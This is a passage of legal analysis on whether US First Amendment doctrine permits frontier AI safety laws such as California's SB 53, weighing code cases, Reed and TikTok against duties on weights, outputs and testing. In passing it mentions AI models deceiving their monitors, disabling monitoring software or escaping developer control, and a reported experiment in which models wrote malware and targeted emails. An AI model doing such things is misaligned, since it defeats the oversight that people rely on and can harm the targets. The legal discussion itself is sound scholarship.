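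Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The government told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but needed a licence to export it electronically. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that the code's function outweighed whatever it expressed. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code and that a court should consider the code's function later, when weighing the government's interest under intermediate scrutiny.

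This is a sensible middle position, but the state should not claim *Junger* as a victory. The Sixth Circuit said the government must show that the harms it fears are real and that its rules would reduce them. It found that the record did not settle whether national security justified the restriction, and sent the case back because the rules had changed. A state relying on the decision would need evidence that its tests and safeguards reduce the danger, not just a description of what a model might do.

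### Code that unlocks films

The state's strongest precedent on computer code is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Film studios had encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. A program called DeCSS removed the encryption, which let people copy the films and send them over the internet. Eric Corley posted DeCSS on the website of his magazine for hackers. A trial judge ordered him to take it down under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans distributing tools for getting around digital locks.

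The Second Circuit agreed with the Sixth that code can be speech, but it distinguished the information DeCSS conveyed to programmers from what the program made a computer do. It held that the DMCA, as the trial judge had applied it, targeted only the program's effect on a computer. The government's interest in preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films was unrelated to suppressing expression, because the judge's order would have applied even if no human could understand DeCSS. The court compared the program to a skeleton key with a slogan engraved on it, which a state could ban because it opens jail cells, regardless of the slogan.

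Corley's lawyers argued that code was no different from a recipe. The court disagreed. A recipe, it said, "cannot yield any functional result without human comprehension", and a person must then decide to follow it and do the work. The court recognized that somebody also had to run DeCSS, but thought a single click was too small a human step to make the code pure speech. This distinction matters for AI because the best precedent for treating software as a machine also treats recipes as speech.

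The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has since reached a similar result about the same Act. Matthew Green, a computer scientist, planned an academic book about security research. Andrew "bunnie" Huang had built a device containing code that defeats a copy-protection system for digital video. According to vLex's *Green v. United States Dep't of Justice*, Huang wanted to publish the code to explain how the technology worked and invite others to improve it. Both men sought an order preventing the government from using the DMCA against them.

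The trial judge thought Green's book was unlikely to break the law, because it would be educational. Huang's code was the harder problem. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) recounts that the government conceded that code written for somebody to read is expressive. But in 2022 the D.C. Circuit held that the DMCA applied to Huang's code because of its function, used intermediate scrutiny, and ruled against him. The decision came seven years after *Reed*, so a state can cite it against the claim that *Reed* made the older code cases obsolete.

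The case returned as a challenge to the Act as a whole, and the government won again in the D.C. Circuit's *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA and the Librarian* says the court held that the anti-circumvention section regulates conduct, not speech. The Association of American Publishers, whose members benefit from the Act, highlighted the court's comparison with an ordinary trespass law, which is not about reading or filming even though people sometimes trespass to do those things.

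These decisions would carry different weight in different states. *Corley* binds federal trial judges in New York, subject to anything the Supreme Court has said since. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion, so a judge in California could treat all five cases as only persuasive.

### Whether weights are expression

Every program in those cases had a human author, but a frontier model's weights have none, at least in the ordinary sense. Engineers choose the data and the training method, and training then sets an enormous number of values that nobody picked individually. This raises the question of whether the First Amendment protects weights at all, which comes before the question in *O'Brien*.

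To decide whether conduct is expressive, courts usually start from *Spence v. Washington* (1974). A college student hung an American flag upside down from his window with a peace symbol taped to it, shortly after the United States invaded Cambodia and National Guardsmen killed four students at Kent State University. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction under a state law against altering the flag. It asked whether he intended to convey a particular message and whether people who saw the flag were likely to understand it, and his display clearly met both conditions.

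Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 article by several scholars who disagreed about whether California's vetoed SB 1047 was good policy, argues that model weights fail this test. No human writes the weights, so they carry nobody's intended message. Nobody can read them either, and leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. The article therefore treats limits on distributing weights as limits on what they do.

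This use of *Spence* has two weaknesses. First, in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court said that protected expression need not have a narrow message that can be summed up, since otherwise the First Amendment would not protect Jackson Pollock's paintings. Second, a developer might publish its weights to make a point, such as that science should be open, and observers would understand that well enough.

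Neither weakness helps the developer much against a rule about securing weights. If publishing the weights is a protest, it resembles burning a draft card. The state worries that anyone who obtains the file can run the model, and it would have the same worry if a thief released the file without saying anything.

### Whose speech an answer is

The state's argument is harder to make about outputs, because they look exactly like speech. *Spence* is also an odd test for outputs, since courts don't ask whether a pamphlet conveys a message that readers are likely to understand before protecting it. The dispute is mainly about whether any speaker with constitutional rights is responsible for the words in the output.

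In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, a 2024 law review article, the law professor Peter Salib makes the fullest argument that a model's outputs are nobody's speech. He considers each possible speaker in turn. A model has no constitutional rights. Its creators do, but they build it to produce almost any text, including ideas they have never thought about and opinions they would reject. He compares them to parents, who do not speak every time their child does. The user is not the speaker either, because she asks a question to get something other than her own thoughts. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people behind it, so it has no right in words that none of them expressed.

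Salib thinks outputs still receive some protection, though less than full protection. The protection would exist either because people have an interest in listening to outputs or because outputs are useful tools for producing speech. He expects courts to review most rules about outputs under intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard.

Atkinson and colleagues go further, arguing that a language model's output is not speech because the model has no intention to communicate, and that users therefore have at most a weak right to receive it. But they allow that the First Amendment might protect some outputs when a developer directs a model towards a particular message.

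The parent analogy seems right for an answer about beetles or the best member of the Beatles, two of Lawfare's examples of subjects a developer may know or care nothing about. It is less convincing when the developer has deliberately trained the model to answer a certain kind of question in a certain way, because parents rarely have that much control over a child. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models using a published constitution that explains how it wants them to behave (Anthropic, January 2026, "Claude's new constitution").

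In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson accept that AI programs have no rights of their own, but suggest that an output may be protected because of its creator's rights. They put more weight on users' rights to listen and to speak with the help of AI. For example, a novelist who uses a model to draft a chapter is speaking, regardless of what the model's engineers intended.

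Corbin Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), published by the think tank TechFreedom, relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expressive. Barthold argues that a developer makes similar choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in *Moody* whether a decision that a company hands over to an AI tool is still a human being's expressive choice. Barthold thinks it is wrong and unworkable to look for a human choice behind every output.

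Barthold's argument about readers does not require a human speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the Postal Service hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court held that the law burdened the *addressee's* rights. Barthold asks why, if an American may receive a Chinese government magazine without official interference, the same should not be true of an answer from a language model.

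A state might reply that it regulates developers and leaves readers alone. Barthold answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), which concerned a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court thought booksellers would then stock only books they had inspected, so the seller's burden "would become the public's burden". A developer facing penalties for bad answers might likewise block many acceptable answers.

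Neither precedent closely resembles a rule about weapons. The law in *Lamont* singled out political propaganda, and Barthold himself argues mostly against proposals to stop chatbots from giving professional advice or befriending minors. The bookseller in *Smith* faced jail for the contents of a single book, whereas SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety plan rather than for an isolated answer. Barthold also concedes that *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) does not help him much. The Court recognised that American academics had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person, but still let the government keep him out of the country.

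But *Lamont* exposes a gap in the argument that outputs are not protected speech. Even if a judge accepts all of Salib's reasoning and protects only the user's interest in listening, under intermediate scrutiny she must still ask whether the state's interest is unrelated to suppressing expression. A state that blocks a recipe because of what the user would learn faces the same difficulty as before. Lawfare quotes this requirement, then explains why SB 1047 served a substantial interest and was well tailored. It argues that the restriction on weights is about what the weights do, but never separately explains why a restriction on outputs is unrelated to expression.

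The Lawfare article also says that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems from criticising the government. That must be correct, so a model's lack of rights cannot settle the matter. The hard question is still what the state is trying to prevent.

### An early ruling on chatbot speech

One federal trial judge has considered whether a chatbot's words are speech, without finally deciding. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son died by suicide. He had been talking to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds before any evidence had been heard.

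The judge refused, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech" and that she was not prepared to hold that the outputs were speech at that stage. She did let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights, which should be the most useful part of the ruling for Barthold's side.

*Garcia* decided less than people on both sides have claimed. The judge left the company free to raise again, with better arguments and evidence, the question of whether outputs are speech. The parties later settled, so neither she nor an appeals court resolved it. A trial judge's ruling would not bind other courts anyway. The case also concerned a private claim for damages, not a state's power to require testing. Still, it shows that a judge may expect developers to argue that outputs are speech rather than assume it.

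### How far the comparison with code goes

The code cases support a fairly clear principle that the government may restrict a text because a machine will execute it, even if people can also read it. Whether this principle helps a frontier AI law depends on what the machine then does.

Model weights seem to fit this argument easily. A computer runs them just as it ran DeCSS, and unlike DeCSS they are unreadable. Running DeCSS also produced expression, in the form of a film, but the studios' loss did not depend on the film's plot, and neither did the crime near the cinemas in *Renton*. The danger of a pathogen recipe, however, depends on what it conveys. Similarly, a law restricting printing presses because of the books they print would be a law about books, even though a press is a machine.

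The word "capability" obscures this difference because it can mean either that a model can take over a computer network or that it can explain to a person how to grow anthrax. An examiner can measure the first by giving the model a simulated network and checking whether it gets in. To measure the second, somebody has to judge what the answer would teach a reader. Both are tests of capability, but that does not make the state's interest in them the same.

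Salib writes that effective safety laws will have to limit what AIs are "allowed to 'say'", and that they may need to cover less dangerous answers too, such as instructions for tear gas or rat poison. He reasons that users often find ways around a model's safeguards, so a mild lapse in testing can signal a serious one after release. He can say this openly because he thinks outputs are not protected speech, but the passage would be awkward for a state that tells a court it is regulating only what a model does.

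A state has one better precedent for instructions that people carry out. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered Recurrence, a program that issued instructions on when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers told customers to follow them "with no second-guessing". The court held that the government could require the sellers to register, because instructions that people follow mechanically do not serve the purposes of the First Amendment, even when they are in words. New York could make the same argument about a model that guides an unskilled person step by step through a laboratory procedure he barely understands.

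That argument might work for some products but would be hard to extend to a general-purpose chatbot. *Vartuli* depended on how the sellers marketed their program, and the court accepted that the same signals might be speech for a customer who used them as advice. Developers usually warn users to check a model's output. Growing a pathogen also takes more judgement than placing an order to buy yen. The same court explained *Vartuli* a year later in *Corley*, and still described a recipe as working only through human understanding.

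Agents make the comparison with code much stronger. When a model sends commands to another company's server, it does what DeCSS did, but nobody has to click first. Salib describes an experiment in which language models gathered information on every British member of parliament elected in 2019, wrote simple malware, and composed a personalised email to each of about 600 of them. The malware is a program in the full sense of *Corley*, but the emails are not, because they work only if someone reads and believes them.

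Agents also revive Fletcher's worry about computers that obey spoken commands. An ordinary English sentence is now a kind of program, because it can set an agent to work. If the government could regulate any text that a machine might carry out, it could soon regulate almost all text. The book and the diskette in *Karn* suggest a limit. The government should have to show that its rule applies *because* a machine will act on the text, and that people remain free to read and discuss the same information.

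With that limit, the analogy gives much the same results as Ely's test. It covers an agent's attack or escape and a working exploit, but not political persuasion or, on *Corley*'s own reasoning, a recipe that a model gives to a person. The state's argument is therefore strong for much of the danger that frontier AI laws address, but weakest for the outputs that SB 53's weapons provision most obviously describes.

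### Rules that escape First Amendment review

Some safety rules do not have to pass the *O'Brien* test. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), a sheriff's deputy in New York found customers having sex and soliciting prostitution in an adult bookshop. A public health law let the authorities impose a one-year closure on any building used for prostitution. New York's highest court applied *O'Brien* and ruled that closing the shop would restrict more expression than necessary, because an order against the illegal activity might have been enough.

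The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that *O'Brien* was the wrong test, since the sexual activity expressed nothing and the law had nothing to do with books. Almost any penalty has some effect on speech. A man in prison can't give speeches in the park, and someone who has paid damages has less money for political advertising, but neither can object to the penalty on First Amendment grounds. Burger said courts should look more closely when expressive conduct prompted the penalty, or when a law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, and for the second he gave the example of a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use.

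*Arcara* protects general laws that happen to apply to AI companies. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the state fines its developer under an ordinary computer-crime law, the developer should not be able to demand First Amendment review on the ground that the fine leaves it less money to train chatbots. The same applies to fire regulations at a data centre.

A law written only for frontier developers fits this argument less well. A challenger would compare it to the tax on ink, because it applies to a handful of companies whose best-known products write text. The state would answer that the threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and that a model trained mainly to control machinery could cross it just as easily. That answer is reasonable, but most judges would probably want to apply at least *O'Brien* before accepting it, unless they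 had already decided that no one's protected expression was involved.

Lawfare makes a comparison close to *Arcara*. The article likens requiring a developer to withhold a model, because a test shows it can design a new bioweapon, to banning outdoor fires in a dry year, which also happens to stop protesters from burning effigies. As with the fire ordinance in *Chiles*, the comparison fits well when the model fails the test by taking over a simulated network, but less well when it fails because of what it wrote.

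Even a completely general law would not protect officials who enforced it selectively. Justice O'Connor agreed with the result in *Arcara* but warned that the case would have been different if the authorities had used the prostitution law as a pretext for closing a shop because of its books. A state that enforced its computer-crime law only against developers whose chatbots criticised the governor could expect the same objection.

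## What Reed v. Town of Gilbert adds

In the encryption and DVD cases, judges mainly asked why the government had restricted a program. Since Reed in 2015, they have had to ask first whether the law's text classifies speech by its content. A state could therefore convince a judge that it only wants to prevent an epidemic and still face strict scrutiny because of how it drafted the law.

### A church's signs

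The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) concerned the sign code of Gilbert, Arizona. Good News Community Church owned no building and held its services in schools and other borrowed places. Each Saturday its members put up 15 to 20 signs giving the time and place of the next service, and took them down around midday on Sunday. The code called these "temporary directional signs" and limited them to six square feet. They could go up no more than 12 hours before the service and had to come down within an hour of it. A political sign could be up to 32 square feet and stay up for months around an election, while an "ideological" sign could be up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. The town cited the church twice and confiscated one of its signs.

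The Ninth Circuit upheld the code because the town had not adopted it out of disagreement with anyone's message. All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six of them, said the lower court had skipped a step, and he set out two inquiries:

1. **The facial inquiry** asks whether the law's text draws distinctions by what people say. A text can do this openly, by naming a subject, or more subtly, by defining speech by "its function or purpose". Either way the law gets strict scrutiny, however innocent the government's motive.
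2. **The justification inquiry** applies to a law whose text is neutral. The law is still content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to the content of speech, or if the government adopted it because it disagreed with a message.

Gilbert's sign code was content based on its face. Thomas pointed out that it set different limits for a sign announcing a book club on John Locke, a sign urging people to vote for one of Locke's followers, and a sign expressing Locke's theory of government. The code then failed strict scrutiny because directional signs are no uglier than political ones and no more likely to distract drivers.

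Good motives do not save a law that is content based on its face, because a later official may have worse ones. Thomas imagined a sign inspector who disliked the church's teachings and used the code to hide its services from the public. A future attorney general could likewise try to misuse SB 53, though the law lets developers, not the attorney general, decide what their safety plans contain.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Breyer, agreed only with the result. She thought Gilbert's distinctions could not pass even "the laugh test", so the Court did not need to announce a strict rule that would endanger sensible laws, such as one exempting "hidden driveway" signs from a permit. Breyer separately listed ordinary rules that depend on content, including securities disclosures, prescription labels and a New York requirement that petting zoos advise visitors to wash their hands.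 A frontier AI law resembles those rules more than it resembles Gilbert's code, but a majority of the Court has never adopted Breyer's flexible approach.

### Where Reed and O'Brien come apart

The justification inquiry closely resembles the third *O'Brien* requirement. Thomas cited *O'Brien* and *Eichman*, the second flag-burning case, as examples of the inquiry. In each case the statute's text was neutral, or nearly so, and the Court then examined the government's interest. A state whose interest depends on the harmfulness of what somebody says will normally fail under both decisions.

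Reed differs most from O'Brien's third requirement in its facial inquiry, under which a law is content based if its text draws distinctions based on a speaker's message. Gilbert wanted safe roads and an attractive town, and neither interest is related to suppressing expression. The town could have satisfied the O'Brien requirement and still faced strict scrutiny because its sign code treated signs differently depending on what they said.

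*Reed* and *O'Brien* also differ on motive, at least in their stated rules. *Reed* condemns a neutral law that the government adopted "because of disagreement with the message", while the *O'Brien* Court refused to strike down a law for an illicit motive. In practice, judges have reconciled these rules by looking for disagreement in a law's text and official justifications, not in individual legislators' remarks.

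A third difference could help a state whose law has several purposes. Under Warren's phrase "in some measure", a law might fail the third O'Brien requirement if even one of its purposes depends on communication. The test in *Reed* is whether the government *cannot* justify the law without referring to content. On a literal reading, a law with one sufficient neutral reason would pass that test, even if the legislature also had one that was not neutral.

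### Rules that require reading

Some lower courts took *Reed* to mean that a law is content-based whenever an official has to read something to apply it. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). The city let businesses install digital signs about things on their own premises but did not let billboard companies digitise signs advertising things elsewhere. The Fifth Circuit had held that this distinction was content-based because an inspector had to read a sign to know which rule applied.

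Justice Sotomayor, writing for five justices, disagreed. She reasoned that the sign's message mattered only for determining whether it advertised something on the site, and that Austin's rule singled out no topic. She compared it with rules on solicitation. An official has to listen to a speaker to know whether they are asking for money, but the rule can be neutral if it covers every cause. Sotomayor also narrowed *Reed*'s phrase "function or purpose". A legislature may not use the function of speech as a proxy for its subject, but not every classification by function is content-based.

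This defeats the simplest argument against frontier AI laws, that they must be content-based because someone has to read what a model wrote. A tester who reads a model's messages to check whether it has disabled its monitoring software does much the same thing as an inspector who reads a billboard to learn where the advertised shop is.

Thomas dissented, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett. He thought the majority had replaced a clear rule with one that exempted any sufficiently broad category of content. He wrote that a sign outside a Catholic bookshop saying "Visit the Holy Land" would probably break Austin's rule, while one saying "Buy More Books" would not. He also listed broad restrictions that the Court had already treated as content-based, including the ban in *Humanitarian Law Project* on advice derived from "specialized knowledge". Sotomayor replied that her opinion cast no doubt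 on the Court's precedents about discrimination by topic.

Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with only part of the result, suggested a way to recognise a distinction that does not depend on content. He wrote that an observer could easily tell whether a billboard was digital even if its message were in a secret code.

The scope of *City of Austin* is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Refining Reed* (2022), published less than two weeks after the decision, explains that courts could limit it to rules about location or extend it to any rule that does not depend on a "substantive message". On the broader reading, even a ban on anonymous posts might count as content-neutral, since it names no topic. A state defending an AI law would want the broader reading, but it would then have to explain why instructions for making a nerve agent are not a substantive message.

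### The effect of speech on its audience

A law whose text is neutral under *City of Austin* can still fail the justification inquiry, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) shows how. Massachusetts made it a crime, with a few exceptions, to stand within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance. The Court held that the text was neutral because a violation depended on where people spoke, not on what they said.

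It then considered the state's reasons for the law, which were blocked doors and crowded pavements. These are a problem whatever causes them. The law would not have been neutral, the Court said, if Massachusetts had been concerned with undesirable effects arising from the "direct impact of speech on its audience", such as the discomfort of women who did not want to hear the protesters. Because the law was neutral, it received intermediate scrutiny, but it was still struck down for burdening much more speech than necessary.

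A state can draw two arguments from this. The first is that an epidemic, too, is a problem whatever causes it. The second is that the direct impact of a pathogen recipe on its reader is only new knowledge, and the deaths come later.

The second argument has some textual support, but the first does not account for why the Massachusetts law was neutral. That law kept silent bystanders off the pavement as well as protesters, because either could block a door. A rule requiring every laboratory to lock up its pathogens would be similar. A rule about what a model may tell its users can help prevent an epidemic only by limiting what those users learn, and nothing in *McCullen* suggests that a state can call such a rule neutral just because it aims to prevent an epidemic.

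### Two reasons for one law

Frontier AI laws address several dangers at once, only some of which depend on communication. The U.S. Supreme Court came closest to explaining how to review such a law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

Congress had made it unlawful from January 19, 2025 for American companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. About 170 million Americans used the app. The Court heard argument on January 10 and ruled on January 17 in an unsigned opinion, cautioning that its analysis was narrow. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law was subject to First Amendment review.

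The TikTok law was fairly easily classified as content-neutral on its face. Congress had singled out TikTok because a foreign adversary controlled it, and TikTok could not escape the law by changing what appeared in users' feeds. The Court contrasted this with laws that regulate speech "based on its function or purpose", citing the material-support law in *Humanitarian Law Project* as an example. Eight justices joined that part of the opinion, so Thomas's description of the specialised-knowledge rule as content-based no longer rests on a dissent.

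TikTok also pointed to the Act's exclusion for apps whose main purpose is to let people post reviews of products, businesses or travel, which does look like a distinction by subject. The Court declined to consider the exclusion because it applied only to the procedure for designating other apps. The question was whether the provisions that burdened TikTok were neutral.

The government gave two justifications for the law. The first was to stop China from collecting personal data that it could use to track federal employees, blackmail people or spy on companies. The Court called this justification "decidedly content agnostic". The second was to stop China from secretly manipulating what Americans saw on the app. TikTok argued that the second justification was based on content and tainted the first, and that the whole law therefore needed strict scrutiny.

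The Court had never decided what standard applies to a law with both kinds of justification, and it did not decide then. It used the challengers' proposed test of whether Congress would have passed the law without the manipulation concern, and found that Congress would have. The House committee's report dealt overwhelmingly with data collection, no legislator seemed to have disputed that risk, and both chambers had passed the law by large majorities. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law.

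Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He had "serious reservations" about whether the law was content-neutral, and he was glad that the Court had not endorsed the manipulation interest, because what the government calls covert manipulation a newspaper might call "editorial discretion". He still voted to uphold the law because he considered the data interest compelling, and he noted that officials had spent years trying alternatives before Congress acted. Gorsuch later wrote the majority opinion in *Chiles*, the talk-therapy case, so his vote here shows that a justice who is strict about whether a law is content-neutral can still be persuaded by a good record.

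Six weeks earlier, the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) had reached the same result through different reasoning. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that the text was neutral. But the government's explanation of the manipulation threat referred to the content of speech and identified Taiwan as a subject on which China might try to influence Americans. No one had pointed to a part of the Act that served the data interest alone, so the court could not review the two interests separately. It assumed that strict scrutiny applied to the whole Act and held that the Act passed. It found both interests compelling, and it found the remedy narrow because TikTok could show exactly the same videos after a sale. When TikTok quoted hostile remarks by members of Congress, Ginsburg cited *O'Brien*'s rule against striking down laws because of legislators' motives.

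Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan would have applied intermediate scrutiny. He admitted that the manipulation concern was "self-evidently connected to speech", since it centred on how American viewers might react. But he did not think it was about any particular content, because China might want to promote true stories about a divisive American issue, or even videos hostile to China if it needed an excuse for a planned action. He also relied on a long history of limits on foreign control of communications, beginning with the radio licensing law of 1912.

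TikTok argued that such an interest was related to the suppression of free expression. Srinivasan replied that Congress was not trying to change the mix of opinions on the app. He reasoned that an interest can depend on an audience's reaction and still be neutral, as long as the government does not care what the audience hears. This view is hard to reconcile with *McCullen*, and the Supreme Court did not adopt it. If courts did accept it, it could help a state restrict covert persuasion by AI systems, whatever the subject. It would do little to support a rule against pathogen recipes, because the state cares what a recipe says.

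The Supreme Court's method is more useful for SB 53 than either lower-court opinion. California can argue that it would have required large developers to write and follow safety plans even if it had worried only about autonomous attacks and models escaping control. That is plausible, because those two dangers make up most of the definition and the committee staff discussed both. But the Court applied this test only because the challengers had asked for it, so a later court could apply a stricter one.

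The test can save a requirement that serves both kinds of interest, but not a filter on answers about pathogens, because such a filter does nothing to stop a model from escaping. And unlike the TikTok law, SB 53 has parts that a court can review separately.

### Age checks and unprotected speech

The Supreme Court has since applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that refers to content. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that makes a commercial website check its visitors' ages if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. An official has to decide what the material depicts to apply that rule, so under the facial inquiry alone, the law should have received strict scrutiny.

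Thomas, who had written *Reed*, wrote for six justices that it did not. States have long had the power to keep minors from material that is obscene for minors, so minors have no First Amendment right to see it. Requiring proof of age is an ordinary way to use that power. Adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid proving their age, so the burden on them was incidental.

This reasoning depends on the speech being unprotected for the people the law tries to keep from it, so it does not excuse every content-based law with a respectable purpose. To use it, a state would have to argue that someone planning a biological attack has no right to instructions for one, and that asking a vaccine researcher to prove her credentials is like asking an adult for identification.

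That comparison is weaker than it first appears for a rule that let qualified users obtain fuller answers, because age is easy to check and courts had recognised the minors' category for decades. No court has made a comparable ruling that detailed information about biology is protected for some adults but not others. In any case, SB 53 does not require identity checks.

Kagan dissented in *Paxton*, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson. She thought the law needed strict scrutiny because it burdened adults' access to protected speech based on its content, though she accepted that it might survive. She did not think a sensible purpose was enough to avoid that scrutiny, which matters to a state that hopes for her support because of her concurrence in *Chiles*.

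### What SB 53's text singles out

SB 53 uses computation and revenue thresholds to determine which companies it covers, regardless of content. A company above both thresholds would have to write a safety plan even if its frontier model refused to discuss biology at all.

These thresholds favour some speakers over others, and the Court warned in *Reed* that a law limited to certain speakers can be a disguised way of controlling what they say. But the Court accepted such a distinction in *TikTok* because the company's "special characteristics" justified it. Training on an enormous scale is a similar characteristic, though revenue is less closely connected to danger.

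The law takes content into account in its definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what a developer must assess and plan for. A developer can't avoid the law by changing what its model says, but it can lighten its duties by training the model to refuse certain questions. TikTok had no such option, and the Court treated that as confirmation that the law it challenged was neutral.

The words most likely to raise a problem under *Reed* are "expert-level assistance" in the weapons provision. California would argue that they describe what a model does, and that assistance need not be verbal, since a model could operate laboratory equipment or order materials. It would also argue that the words don't cover weapons as a topic, because a model can explain the history of the Manhattan Project or argue for or against disarmament without giving anyone expert-level help. On this account, the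 phrase works like solicitation in *City of Austin*, which officials may regulate even though they have to listen to what someone says to identify it.

A challenger would answer that solicitation rules are neutral because they cover every cause, while SB 53 names four kinds of weapon. Equally expert help with a bank robbery does not count under this provision. The category can be content-based even though it leaves out most speech about weapons. Gilbert's definition of a political sign left out most political speech, because it covered only temporary signs "designed to influence the outcome of an election", and the Court still held it content-based. The challenger would then cite *TikTok* for the point that a law against specialised help to terrorists regulates speech by its function or purpose.

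The challenger has the stronger argument whenever the assistance consists of telling a person something. To apply the provision, an examiner has to understand the answer well enough to judge whether its quality is "expert-level" and whether its subject is a "weapon." In Alito's terms, nobody could tell whether an answer in a secret code gave expert-level help with nerve gas. California's reply is much stronger when the model runs the equipment itself, because an observer could then see what the model had made.

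By listing only the worst weapons, California's legislature made the provision easier to justify but also more obviously about a particular subject. If it had written "expert-level assistance with any serious crime", the provision would look more like a neutral rule about solicitation, but it would also reach far more speech and be harder to defend under strict scrutiny.

California's best remaining argument, which it would also make in response to *Humanitarian Law Project*, is that SB 53 requires a developer to plan for a risk and doesn't forbid any answer. As with that case, the argument is less convincing once the plan commits the developer to blocking answers, because the state can then seek penalties if the developer lets them through.

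### The exclusion for public information

The exclusion for information that is already public seems to help California as evidence of purpose, because it suggests that the state was concerned with added danger. Under *Reed*, a court would also ask whether the exclusion distinguishes between outputs based on their content.

California would compare the exclusion to Austin's rule because both make the law's treatment of a sentence depend on a fact outside the sentence. An inspector in Austin reads a sign to see how it relates to the building behind it, and someone applying SB 53 reads an output to see how it relates to what people can already find. The same paragraph could be covered in March and excluded in June if a journal published its contents in between.

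A challenger would say that the outside fact here is other speech, whereas in Austin it was a location. The exclusion burdens new knowledge and leaves old knowledge alone, which is a disturbing distinction in a law that affects scientific writing. The reviews exclusion in the TikTok law escaped scrutiny because it did not affect TikTok, but this exclusion is part of the definition that applies to every developer.

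Applying the exclusion requires someone to compare what outputs say with what others have published, so in that sense it sorts them by content. But *City of Austin* holds that having to read speech is not enough to make a rule content based, and the exclusion favors no topic or opinion. Breyer's concurrence in that case lists copyright infringement among the many ordinary laws that depend on the content of speech, and copyright cases often involve comparing one text with another.

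More importantly, California would have the same difficulty with or without the exclusion. If the legislature deleted it, the provision would still name four kinds of weapon, and it would burden more speech than it does now, including recipes that anyone can find in a library. So the exclusion should do the state little harm under the facial inquiry and some good under strict scrutiny, where it helps to show narrow tailoring. It hurts the state mainly in the justification inquiry, where it makes it harder to deny that the weapons provision is partly about information.

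### Which provisions are at risk

*Reed* probably does not make SB 53's duties as a whole content-based. The law covers developers based on neutral criteria, most of its definition concerns what a model does, and the state can justify the general duty to plan without referring to what any model says. The weapons provision is an exception to the extent that it leads the state to require limits on what a model tells people. A court that treated those limits as a regulation of speech would probably find them content-based under the facial inquiry, and could also do so under the justification inquiry by following *McCullen*.

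The risk is much lower for **autonomous attacks and crimes**. An observer could establish that a model had shut down a power grid without reading its output. Extortion and theft by false pretence are at slightly more risk because a model usually commits them with words. But those crimes can involve any subject, just as solicitation can serve any cause, and fraud and threats have little First Amendment protection. The requirement that the model act without meaningful human oversight also excludes ordinary conversations in which a person asks for information and decides how to use it.

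**Loss of control** carries the least risk of being treated as content-based. Whether a model has evaded its developer does not depend on the topic of anything it wrote, and the danger would be the same if it had written nothing. A reviewer may have to read the model's messages to discover that it deceived its monitors, but after *City of Austin* the need to read them should not make the duty content-based.

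These differences affect what a developer could gain by suing. In *TikTok* the Court looked only at the provisions that burdened the company before it. So a developer that objected to guarding its weights or planning for a model's escape could not expect to get strict scrutiny by pointing to the words "expert-level assistance" elsewhere in the definition. It would have to challenge the tests or filters it had adopted because of the weapons provision. Because SB 53 lets each developer write its own plan, the state would answer that the developer had chosen those measures itself.

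## The test applied to each kind of duty

A developer that sues over a safety law has to challenge a particular duty the law imposes. Testing a model produces text that almost nobody outside the company reads. Securing a model's weights produces no text, while withholding a model prevents everything it would have written. A court could therefore find that one duty meets the third *O'Brien* requirement, that the government's interest be unrelated to suppressing expression, and that another duty in the same statute does not. No court appears to have applied the requirement to any of these duties.

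### Testing

A testing duty regulates an experiment. The developer's staff or contractors put a model in a simulated network, or question it about pathogens, and record what it does. Testing costs money and may delay a release, but a test alone doesn't keep anyone from reading anything.

The state's best argument is that testing is close to the opposite of suppression. To learn whether a model can help with a nerve agent, examiners have to get it to write the kind of text a censor would usually try to suppress. The state would also learn something useful about the product from the test even if the developer then released it unchanged.

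A challenger would argue that a state orders such a test so that somebody will act on the score, which for questions about weapons usually means blocking text. On this view, the test is part of a restriction on speech, and a court should judge the testing and the blocking together.

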